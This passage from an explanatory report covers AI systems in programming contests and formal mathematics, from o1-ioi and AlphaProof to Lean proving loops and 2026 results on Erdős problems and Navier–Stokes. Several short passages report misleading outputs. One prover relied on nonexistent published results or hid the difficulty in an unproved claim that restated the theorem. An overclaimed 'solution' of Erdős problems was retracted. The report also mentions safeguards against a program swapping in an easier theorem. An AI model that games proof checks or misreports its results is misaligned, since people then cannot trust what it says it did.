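| o1-ioi, without a selection strategy | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, with its full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

To make o1-ioi, OpenAI gave o1 more reinforcement learning on programming problems and added a strategy, similar to AlphaCode's, designed for the 2024 IOI. The system split each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. The model also wrote test inputs, and the system grouped the programs by their outputs on these inputs. It ranked the groups using the public tests, the model's own tests and a learned scoring function, then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks. OpenAI had tuned the ranking on problems from earlier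 olympiads.

The selection strategy raised o1-ioi's Codeforces rating by 407 points, 285 of which came from rejecting programs that failed the public tests. At the olympiad, o1-ioi had the same time and submission limits as the students.

| System and method of selection | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random selection | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, hand-designed strategy | 50 | 213 |
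| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3, simple rule | 50 | 395.64 |

The gold medal threshold was about 360. With 213 points, o1-ioi placed in the 49th percentile. Its Codeforces rating was in the 98th, but competition is stronger at the IOI because countries send their best students. The score of 362.14 isn't comparable with a student's because it relied on thousands of submissions to the hidden tests. It does show that o1-ioi had written enough good programs for a gold medal and that its strategy failed to pick them out.

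OpenAI ran o3 on the same problems after the olympiad. The model received each problem whole and answered it 1,024 times, and OpenAI submitted the 50 answers that had used the most computation. During training, o3 had developed a way to check its own work. When it was hard to tell whether a fast program was right, o3 often also wrote a slow, simple one and compared their outputs on small inputs. In the earlier Backspace example, this would mean using answer A to check answer C on short strings.

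OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning had made the hand-designed strategy unnecessary. The scores support this for o3, but they don't isolate the cause, because OpenAI had trained o3 with much more computation than o1 and on newer data. OpenAI also did not report how o3 would have scored with the old strategy added. The method still involved generating many answers and submitting a small share of them.

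### The contests of 2025 and 2026

At the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, only five of the 330 human contestants scored higher than an OpenAI system, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. OpenAI said it had not trained the system specifically for the olympiad.

Hand-designed selection remained useful for weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold medal level on the same problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. Their system wrote many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each group in turn, much as o1-ioi had done.

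OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, and the best human team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that OpenAI kept to the five-hour limit and that an official judge evaluated its submissions alongside the students'. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, and an experimental model solved the last and hardest one after nine submissions. An OpenAI researcher confirmed to Willison (2025) that the models could run code but had no internet access.

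Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems at the same finals, which Google DeepMind (2025) says would have placed it second among the university teams. The ICPC adds up the time from the start of the contest to each solution, and Gemini's total was 677 minutes.

There has been no ICPC World Finals since then. In May 2026 the University of Minnesota's *UMN Team Advances to ICPC World Finals in Dubai* (2026) gave November as the date of the next one, but the ICPC website now lists it for April 2027.

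OpenAI sponsored the 2026 World Tour Finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser, and entered a system in an exhibition match against the finalists. The system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. Two problems were unusually hard even for this contest. After two hours the system had failed several times at both, and it solved the first of them only after about three hours. The Decoder quotes a well-known competitor, Psyho, who observed that AI used to either solve a problem quickly or get nowhere, and that this was no longer true. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the company's systems could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

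A year earlier, an OpenAI system had come second to Psyho in another AtCoder final. Entrants in that contest had ten hours to find the best approximate solution to one large problem, so the two results don't measure progress on the same task.

In August 2026 NVIDIA ran a larger model, Ultra-CC, on the IOI problems during the olympiad in Tashkent. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The gold medal threshold was 361.12, and the best of nearly 400 students, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, as Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) reports. Ficek and colleagues believe that no AI system had previously outscored the top contestant on a set of IOI problems. The run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it, but NVIDIA kept to the students' limits on time, internet access and submissions.

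Ultra-CC had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions, and NVIDIA did not give it the further reinforcement learning that Nano-CC had received. Much of its score came from how it used its 50 submissions. In each of the first four rounds, it wrote 200 programs per problem, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used their subtask scores to write the next round's programs. In the fifth round, it wrote 1,000 programs and ran them on its own tests to choose ten. On the 2025 problems, an earlier Ultra-CC had scored 304 points with one answer per problem and 502 with the standard version of this procedure, which used 200 programs in every round.

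NVIDIA stored the model's weights with less precision so that it could run the model more often. This lowered the model's score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% with one answer per problem, but let each chip produce text 3.7 times as fast. The company expected the extra attempts to more than make up for the lost accuracy.

The live result was not a fluke, since five later runs of the standard procedure averaged 521.7. The lowest scored 495.0, just under Xu's score. But the contest was equal only in time and submissions, because NVIDIA used up to 760 of its GB300 chips at once.

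## How does a machine find a proof that a computer can check?

A program that looks for proofs in Lean gets more reliable feedback than one that enters coding contests, because a test suite can miss a mistake and Lean checks every step. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof looked for proofs one step at a time, much as AlphaZero looks for moves, and solved three problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. By late 2026, general language models did better with a simpler method. They wrote a whole Lean file, read the error messages and revised the file until Lean accepted the proof.

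### A short proof in Lean

The following theorem states that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true.

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

P and Q stand for any two statements, ∧ means "and", and h names the assumption that both are true. The goal is Q ∧ P. The lines after "by" are tactics, which are commands that prove a goal or turn it into simpler goals.

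| Tactic | Effect | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | Q ∧ P |
| constructor | Splits the goal into two | Q, P |
| exact h.right | Proves Q from the second half of h | P |
| exact h.left | Proves P from the first half of h | None |

As Lean runs the tactics, it builds a complete record of the argument, called the proof term. Here the term is ⟨h.right, h.left⟩, a proof of Q paired with a proof of P. A small program called the kernel then checks that the term proves the theorem. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that the tactics can be untrusted programs, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. A mathematician therefore has to trust the kernel, but not the AI system that chose the tactics.

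Longer proofs use stronger tactics and draw on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. Lean also lets an author outline a proof first by writing "sorry" in place of any missing proof, so a final check has to reject any file that still contains "sorry". *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public proving service that checks that the theorem is still the one the user submitted, since a program could otherwise replace it with an easier one. The service also allows only Lean's three standard axioms and runs the finished proof through the kernel again. These checks don't establish that the Lean statement means what its author intended.

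### Proof search as a game

A proof attempt resembles a game for one player. The position consists of the current goals and assumptions, each move is a tactic, and the player wins when no goals remain. A policy network can suggest tactics, and a value network can estimate how much of the proof is left. But there are important differences from Go:

- There is no opponent. A Go program has to commit to a move and wait for the reply, while a prover can return to any earlier position.
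- The choice of moves is unlimited. A tactic is a piece of text, and it may contain a formula or an intermediate claim that the program has made up.
- Every subgoal needs a proof. In the example above, proving Q is useless unless the program also proves P. Subgoals are a little like an opponent's possible replies, since a winning plan in chess needs an answer to each of them.
- There is no standard starting position. A Go program can practise endlessly from an empty board, but a prover needs a supply of theorems.

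Polu and Sutskever's *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-f, an early language model for this task. GPT-f wrote proofs in Metamath, a language that spells out every step. It proposed steps, and a value function that OpenAI repeatedly retrained helped guide the search. According to Jiang and colleagues, 23 of GPT-f's proofs were accepted into Metamath's main library, and they were shorter than the existing ones.

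Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, based their search on AlphaZero's. GPT-f had proved 56.5% of a set of Metamath theorems kept out of training, and the new system proved 65.4%. Its score rose to 82.6% when it also trained on its own attempts at those theorems. That training included the statements of the test theorems but not the human proofs, so the higher score measures how well the system adapted to a known list of targets.

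### AlphaGeometry: a deduction engine and a source of new points

Olympiad geometry is hard to state in Lean, so DeepMind built a separate system for it, called AlphaGeometry. Its symbolic engine derives new facts by applying fixed rules of geometry, and its language model suggests additions to the figure.

Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to show that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine derives what it can and gets stuck. The language model then proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC. Now BD = CD, AB = AC, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. The engine deduces that the two triangles are congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal. In harder problems the system may need several rounds of this.

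The engine's deductions are mechanical, but the model has to learn which points to add to a figure, because the possibilities are endless. Few human proofs existed in a form that a computer could read, so Trinh, Wu and He (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, generated millions of theorems and proofs instead. They drew random figures, had the engine derive facts about them, and traced each fact back to the points it depended on. When a proof used a point that the theorem didn't mention, that point became an example of a useful addition.

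AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the best earlier method solved ten. Its successor, AlphaGeometry 2, had a stronger language model, about ten times as much artificial training data and an engine about a hundred times as fast. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83% of the IMO geometry problems of the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for the original. The original's 25 out of 30 is also 83%, but that set included only problems its restricted language could express.

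### How AlphaProof got its practice problems

AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's combination of learning and search to Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 3 billion adjustable numbers that takes the current goals and assumptions as text input. It suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. DeepMind first trained it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 examples of tactics from human proofs in Mathlib.

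For further practice, AlphaProof needed many more problems than people had written in Lean. DeepMind produced them by autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a language such as Lean. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand, and the team trained a version of Google's Gemini model on these examples. To create more training examples, the model translated problems that already had a correct Lean version, and the team kept each translation that AlphaProof could prove equivalent to the existing one.

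The translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, writing many versions of each problem. Shortly before the 2024 olympiad, it correctly translated 60% of a test set of 50 IMO problems on the first try. Many of the 80 million statements were therefore probably mistranslations, but AlphaProof could still learn from them. For example, if the translator drops the words "greater than 2" from "every prime number greater than 2 is odd", the resulting statement is false, and AlphaProof can practise disproving it.

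The main training repeated these steps:

1. A scheduler picks a statement and decides at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove it. It favours new statements and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time.
2. AlphaProof searches for a proof or disproof. It gets more search for a statement after each recent failure, from 250 passes through the tree up to 16,000.
3. Lean checks the result.
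4. The network trains on the tactics in successful proofs and disproofs, mixed with some human examples from Mathlib.

AlphaProof's network did not learn from failed attempts, whereas AlphaZero learned from lost games as well as won ones. Training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 tensor processing units (TPUs) for 20 days. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days. By the end of training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 passes. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

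### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

AlphaProof's search follows the same kind of rule as AlphaGo's, which adds a bonus for promising but little-tried moves to an estimate of each move's value. In AlphaProof the value depends on n, the estimated number of tactics left:

Q = 0.99^(n − 1)

A tactic that leaves about five more tactics to complete the proof has a Q of 0.96, and one that leaves about 50 has a Q of 0.61, so the search favors the shorter route. If a tactic produces several subgoals, only the one that needs the most tactics counts. For example, two subgoals that need three and eight tactics count as eight, not eleven. This encourages AlphaProof to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

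When the search chooses which subgoal to work on, it replaces Q with 1 − Q. A subgoal with 50 tactics to go then scores 0.39 and one with five scores 0.04, so the search tends to start with the harder one. This avoids wasted work, because proving the easier subgoals is no use if AlphaProof can't prove the hardest one.

The number of possible tactics is unlimited, so the network suggests only six at each new position, and more if the search keeps returning there. With the settings in Hubert and colleagues' supplement, the second six come after about 2,150 visits. Because no opponent takes turns, AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole attempt and never has to commit to a tactic.

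### Training on variants of a hard problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps learning after it is given the problem. A Gemini model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of it in Lean, including special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then repeats its training loop on the original problem and these variants. A mathematician who is stuck may similarly try a simpler case first.

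Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three collections of problems. MiniF2F contains high-school contest problems, the IMO set contains 258 past non-geometry problems, and the Putnam set contains 189 problems from the main North American contest for undergraduates.

| System | Computing per problem | miniF2F | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the best earlier prover | — | 88.9% | — | 5.3% |
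| AlphaProof, search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, search only | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof, training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| AlphaProof, training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The miniF2F figures are not strictly comparable, because DeepMind corrected faulty problems in its copy.

Training on variants added about 15 percentage points on the IMO and Putnam sets, but it used up to a thousand times as much computing as the longer search. That is about five points for every tenfold increase in computing, compared with about four for search alone. Scores therefore kept rising at a similar rate, at a scale where more search alone might have helped less.

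AlphaProof was much weaker in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. With the largest budget, it solved 20% of the IMO's combinatorics problems, compared with 73% in algebra and 76% in number theory. The translator also did worse in combinatorics, where 33% of its translations were correct, compared with more than 75% in the other two subjects. Poorer practice material may therefore explain part of the gap in AlphaProof's results.

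### The 2024 olympiad

DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training before the organisers released the 2024 IMO problems.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Solved by AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | Solved by AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | |
| 4 | Geometry | Solved by AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | |
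| 6 | Algebra | Solved by AlphaProof | 2–3 days |

The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave full marks to all four solutions. The total of 28 points out of 42 was in the silver-medal range, one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. Only five contestants solved Problem 6. AlphaProof had far more time than the contestants, who get two sessions of four and a half hours.

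People translated the problems into formal language by hand. Experts failed to translate Problem 5 into Lean on the first day. In a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic translator succeeded with Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved. Human translation was therefore probably not essential to the result.

Problems 1, 2 and 6 required an answer, such as all the numbers with a certain property, as well as a proof. Gemini suggested 500 candidate answers for each problem, and AlphaProof tried to disprove each one with ten minutes of search. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

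Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that few academic groups could afford this kind of training, and that taking days to solve a problem leaves much room for improvement. They also note that contest problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research mathematicians often have to create new ones.

### Writing and repairing whole proofs

In 2025 developers began to move away from provers that choose one tactic at a time. Some provers that anyone could download, such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2, wrote Lean proofs mixed with explanations in ordinary language. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, still used tree search but added informal reasoning, and it performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam contest.

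The clearest test of the older approach against the newer one came from DeepMind itself. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe a set of provers called AlphaProof Nexus. The simplest one is a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a loop:

1. The model receives a Lean file that contains the theorem, with "sorry" in place of the proof.
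2. It thinks about the problem in ordinary language and edits the file, often by breaking the proof into smaller claims and leaving some of them unproved.
3. Lean checks the file and returns any errors, which the model tries to fix.
4. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the model adds notes on what it has learned, and a new session starts from the edited file.
5. The loop stops when there are no gaps left and the theorem is unchanged.

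The most elaborate version can also call AlphaProof to fill individual gaps, and it keeps a collection of partial proofs that it develops further with a method like AlphaEvolve's. Lean can confirm a finished proof but can't measure how close an unfinished one is to completion, so cheaper Gemini models compare the partial proofs and give them Elo ratings.

Erdős problem 125, one of the elaborate system's successes, shows how these parts work together. It concerns two sets of numbers: those whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is, roughly, whether sums of one number from each set make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers, however far you count. In one session the language model guessed that the answer was no and divided the proof into four claims. AlphaProof proved three. The model judged the fourth too large a step and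 split it into smaller claims, all of which AlphaProof then proved.

DeepMind ran the elaborate system on 353 open Erdős problems and solved nine. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the money spent on the other 344. When the system failed, it had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved claim that restated the theorem. Sometimes it relied on published results that did not exist.

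Afterwards, DeepMind tried other designs on the nine solved problems. The simple loop also solved all nine, but it solved none when it used smaller Gemini models. AlphaProof searching on its own also solved none. The simple loop cost two to five times as much as the elaborate system on problems 125 and 138, but about half as much on the other problems the team compared in detail.

The strong language model was therefore essential, while the extra components helped only on some problems. If anything, the test favored the elaborate system, because it included only problems that system had already solved. The result surprised Tsoukalas and colleagues, who had chosen the elaborate design because simple loops did poorly on contest problems when they planned the work. They credit the simple loop's improvement to better language models and Lean's feedback.

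### How much machinery does a language model need?

Later in 2026, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues at Meta tested the same idea more widely in *h1*, comparing a simple loop with more elaborate systems running the same language model. One of these, Goedel-Architect, divides a theorem into smaller claims and assigns them to separate agents. With the openly available model DeepSeek V4 Flash, four attempts and proofs in ordinary language to start from, it solved 597 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, the full Putnam collection, at a cost of $1.47 per problem. The simple loop solved 598 at $1.08 per problem, in one long attempt without those proofs.

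Across 707 problems, the Meta team found only two that an elaborate system solved and the team's own loop did not. One was Erdős problem 125, where Lean timed out on all 16 attempts. The overall result agrees with DeepMind's finding that the elaborate design helps most on a few hard problems.

The details of a simple loop still make a large difference. Using Gemini 3 Flash, Meta's loop solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems, but only 49 without tools for searching Mathlib and testing parts of a proof. AxProverBase, another simple loop with the same model and budget, solved 18. It rewrote the whole proof after each round of feedback, while Meta's loop let the model make small edits and see the result immediately.

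By November, a proof of a typical contest problem cost very little. The table gives PutnamBench results from Ganguly et al. and Moalla et al.

| System | Language model | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (2025) | Trained for proving | 12.8% | — |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 (2025) | Trained for proving | 86.5% | About $300 |
| Leanstral 1.5 (2026) | Trained for proving | 87.5% | $4 |
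| h1 (2026) | GPT-5.5, general-purpose | 100% | $17.86 |
| EUREKA (2026) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, general-purpose | 99.7% | $0.17 |

AlphaProof's 500 TPU-days per problem cost about $26,000 at the TPU price that Tsoukalas and colleagues give, and it solved 56% of its smaller Putnam set. Neither that figure nor EUREKA's 17 cents includes the cost of training the system. Newer models may also have seen solutions to old contest problems. The 2026 IMO is a better test for GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI released the model before the contest. In Meta's loop, it solved all six problems for about $8 each, starting from Lean statements prepared by the company Axiom.

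These provers still search, but differently from AlphaProof. AlphaProof's network took only the current goals as input and chose the next tactic. A language model can plan the whole argument in ordinary language, write down the main claims and return to any part that fails. In EUREKA's recorded runs, the model did most of its reasoning in the first third of an attempt and spent the rest mainly testing steps in Lean. EUREKA solved 86% of PutnamBench on the first attempt and most of the remaining problems by restarting from its saved work.

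Gaps in Mathlib are a greater obstacle than contest problems. On a set of graduate-level problems about random processes, EUREKA proved 97% of the theorems that used concepts defined in Mathlib or in the set's shared files, but 72% of those that had to describe missing concepts through extra assumptions.

### Checking whole research papers

A contest proof usually fits in one file, but a research paper may depend on dozens of intermediate results and new definitions. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that translated seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems into Lean. The system proved 258 theorems and lemmas in the process and left no gaps.

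*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organises work on a proof as a network of claims. Before agents start on the smaller claims, Lean has to confirm that these would together prove the larger one. Several agents can then work at the same time without the risk that their results won't fit together. Of 121 problems in theoretical computer science from the papers that OpenAI posted in October 2026, 22 still lacked a complete Lean proof. Turing Agent completed proofs for three of these 22 using DeepSeek models, and one of the three took about a hundred intermediate claims.

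## How did AI get from olympiad problems to famous open ones?

In July 2025, general language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad without using Lean. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Over those sixteen months, the models improved and AI companies began to run them for days on a single problem, sometimes in groups of thousands. Human help ranged from one prompt to most of a year's work. Lean became the main way to check the biggest results, because people could not have read the proofs quickly enough.

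### Gold medals in ordinary language

An experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 points at the 2025 olympiad, the minimum for gold. Unlike DeepMind's specialised systems the year before, they worked under much the same conditions as the contestants.

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | OpenAI's model and Deep Think, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
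| Problems | People translated them into formal language | The models read the original text |
| Time | Up to three days for one problem | Two sessions of four and a half hours |
| Answers | Formal proofs | Proofs in ordinary language |
| Solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Score | 28 of 42 (silver) | 35 of 42 (gold) |

Without Lean, people had to check the answers. The olympiad's own coordinators marked Google's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Both models failed on Problem 6, which was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2,025 × 2,025 grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. Problem 6 is a combinatorics problem, and AlphaProof had also failed in combinatorics.

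OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing at test time, not methods designed for the olympiad. Deep Think explored several lines of reasoning at once before settling on an answer, and Google had given it worked solutions and general hints about olympiad problems. In their announcements, neither company said how much computing its model used or how it graded written proofs during training, which is harder than running a contest program on a set of tests.

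A year later, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on the 2026 olympiad, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. According to NDTV, seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems in Lean.

By then the olympiad could no longer distinguish the best systems. It had also never tested research ability, because the organisers choose problems that have fairly short solutions and need only school-level concepts. With an open problem, nobody knows for certain whether the statement is true, how long a proof would be or which field of mathematics it would come from.

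### Erdős problems and forgotten answers

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, some famous and some that hardly anyone had tried. Thomas Bloom lists them on a website, where "open" means only that he does not know of a solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved them, and Weil deleted the post.

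Mathematicians can overlook old papers too. In the same month, Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon settled Erdős problem 707, which concerns sets like {1, 2, 4, 8, 13}, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same difference. Erdős believed that any such set could be extended to a perfect difference set, whose differences give every remainder except zero exactly once when divided by a certain number. For example, the differences in {1, 2, 4} give each of the remainders 1 to 6 once when divided by 7. Alexeev and Mixon showed that {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} cannot be extended in this way. While writing up the result, they discovered that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample in 1947, about three decades before Erdős posed the problem.

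The project history of Lean lists problem 707 as resolved with a "vibe-coded" proof, meaning a chatbot wrote the code from instructions in ordinary language. ChatGPT contributed Lean proofs of both counterexamples, so this was a success for AI more in checking mathematics than in discovering it.

Finding a lost answer saves mathematicians work, but it isn't evidence that a model can solve an unsolved problem. Problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, is better evidence. Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, got a proof from a language model, and Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* counts the proof among the year's prominent AI results.

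### Two counterexamples

If you place four points at the corners of a square with sides of length one, four pairs are exactly one unit apart. If you arrange them as two equilateral triangles that share a side, five pairs are. The unit distance conjecture is about how quickly the largest possible number of such pairs grows as you add points. Erdős conjectured that for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number for n points stays below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough.

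The conjecture is about growth, so the counterexample that OpenAI's internal model found in May 2026 had to be a family of ever larger arrangements, not a single drawing. It also needed a proof that the number of pairs keeps exceeding n raised to some fixed power greater than 1. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem.

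Two months later, a much shorter counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into a new list by adding and multiplying. One such map turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²), and you can undo it by subtracting x². Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small areas, is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, whenever this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

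Alpöge's counterexample, found with Claude, is a map in three dimensions with a determinant of −2 everywhere. It sends several points to the same place, so it has no inverse. The formula fits in one social media post, and mathematicians could check it with routine algebra. It refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case is still open, according to Monash Lens.

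### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. With u for the velocity of the fluid at each point, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. On the right, ν∆u is the effect of viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out differences in speed. The next term, −∇p, is the push from high pressure towards low pressure, and f is any outside force, such as stirring. A second equation requires the fluid to keep the same density. Without viscosity, these become the Euler equations.

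In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for finding out whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. A real fluid can't do this, so a blowup would mean the equations stop describing the fluid. The institute accepts a proof of any of four statements. Under statements A and B, a flow without an outside force always stays smooth. Under C and D, a flow can break down, possibly with a smooth outside force acting on it.

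The outside force makes a blowup easier to construct. A mathematician can write down a flow that blows up and then choose the force f that makes the two sides of the equation equal. Usually f blows up as well, which proves nothing interesting. The hard part is to design the flow so that the enormous terms cancel almost exactly and leave a smooth force.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a promising way to do this. Tao (2026) explains that they build the flow in stages, each time adding a small, rapidly varying correction. The slower parts of the flow amplify the correction until it dominates, in time for the next stage. Their forces were not perfectly smooth, but by September 2026, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had extended the method to get a smooth force for several fluid equations, including Euler's, as Tao notes in *Finite time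 blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026). AI contributed significantly to their arguments, and they had a Lean proof.

On 8 September OpenAI published a blowup solution for the full Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and forms a spinning vortex. The vortex spirals inwards and stretches, and its centre shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite. This establishes statements C and D of the Millennium Prize problem.

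The company used an unreleased model, much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, that it had begun training on 28 August. The model ran as many agents at once, which could exchange messages within their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The work went as follows:

1. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. It set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier questions. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others that they can blow up.
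2. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and found a blowup for the Euler equations without any outside force. This was one of the "easier" questions, and the result surprised OpenAI.
3. Staff moved agents from the other Clay problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available.
4. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts.
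5. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of around 10,000 agents completed the proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

The agents found the argument, but people chose the problem, decided when to concentrate on it and passed ideas between groups. The agents could probably also consult earlier papers on fluid equations, since they had a copy of the internet.

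Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof by far the most important an AI model had produced. The main mathematical objection was to the outside force, which Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* describes as a controversial loophole in the prize rules, although the proof seems to qualify. OpenAI does not plan to claim the money.

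### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up his and Alpöge's approach after hearing about their unpublished work. The two had worked on the problem for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's account of a conversation in which OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt only after receiving information about their work. Buckmaster says he also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and got no answer. Scientific American reports that he alleged in the same statement that OpenAI had completed the work with a single prompt.

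OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, but denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. Its mathematician Sébastien Bubeck told reporters that the model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means, but according to Scientific American, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. OpenAI first wrote that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model (Awan, 2026, *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*), but the project had lasted almost a year.

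OpenAI says its run involved several rounds of prompts, which contradicts the single-prompt allegation. Outsiders can't settle the question about training data. But both sides' accounts imply that the rumour mattered, because it suggested to OpenAI that such problems were within reach. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw is now enough for someone to set agents looking for it.

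### October: 722 manuscripts and local smoothing

A month after Navier–Stokes, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Williams counts 706 significant results and writes that mathematicians now call the event "The Drop". In *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model made some progress on roughly 9% of them. That rate is more useful than the number of papers, though it combines full solutions with partial ones.

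Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) on the Xena Project, a blog about Lean in mathematics. Lean would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign. Readers had to find such errors themselves in the other 55%, and hundreds of papers on different subjects had arrived on the same day.

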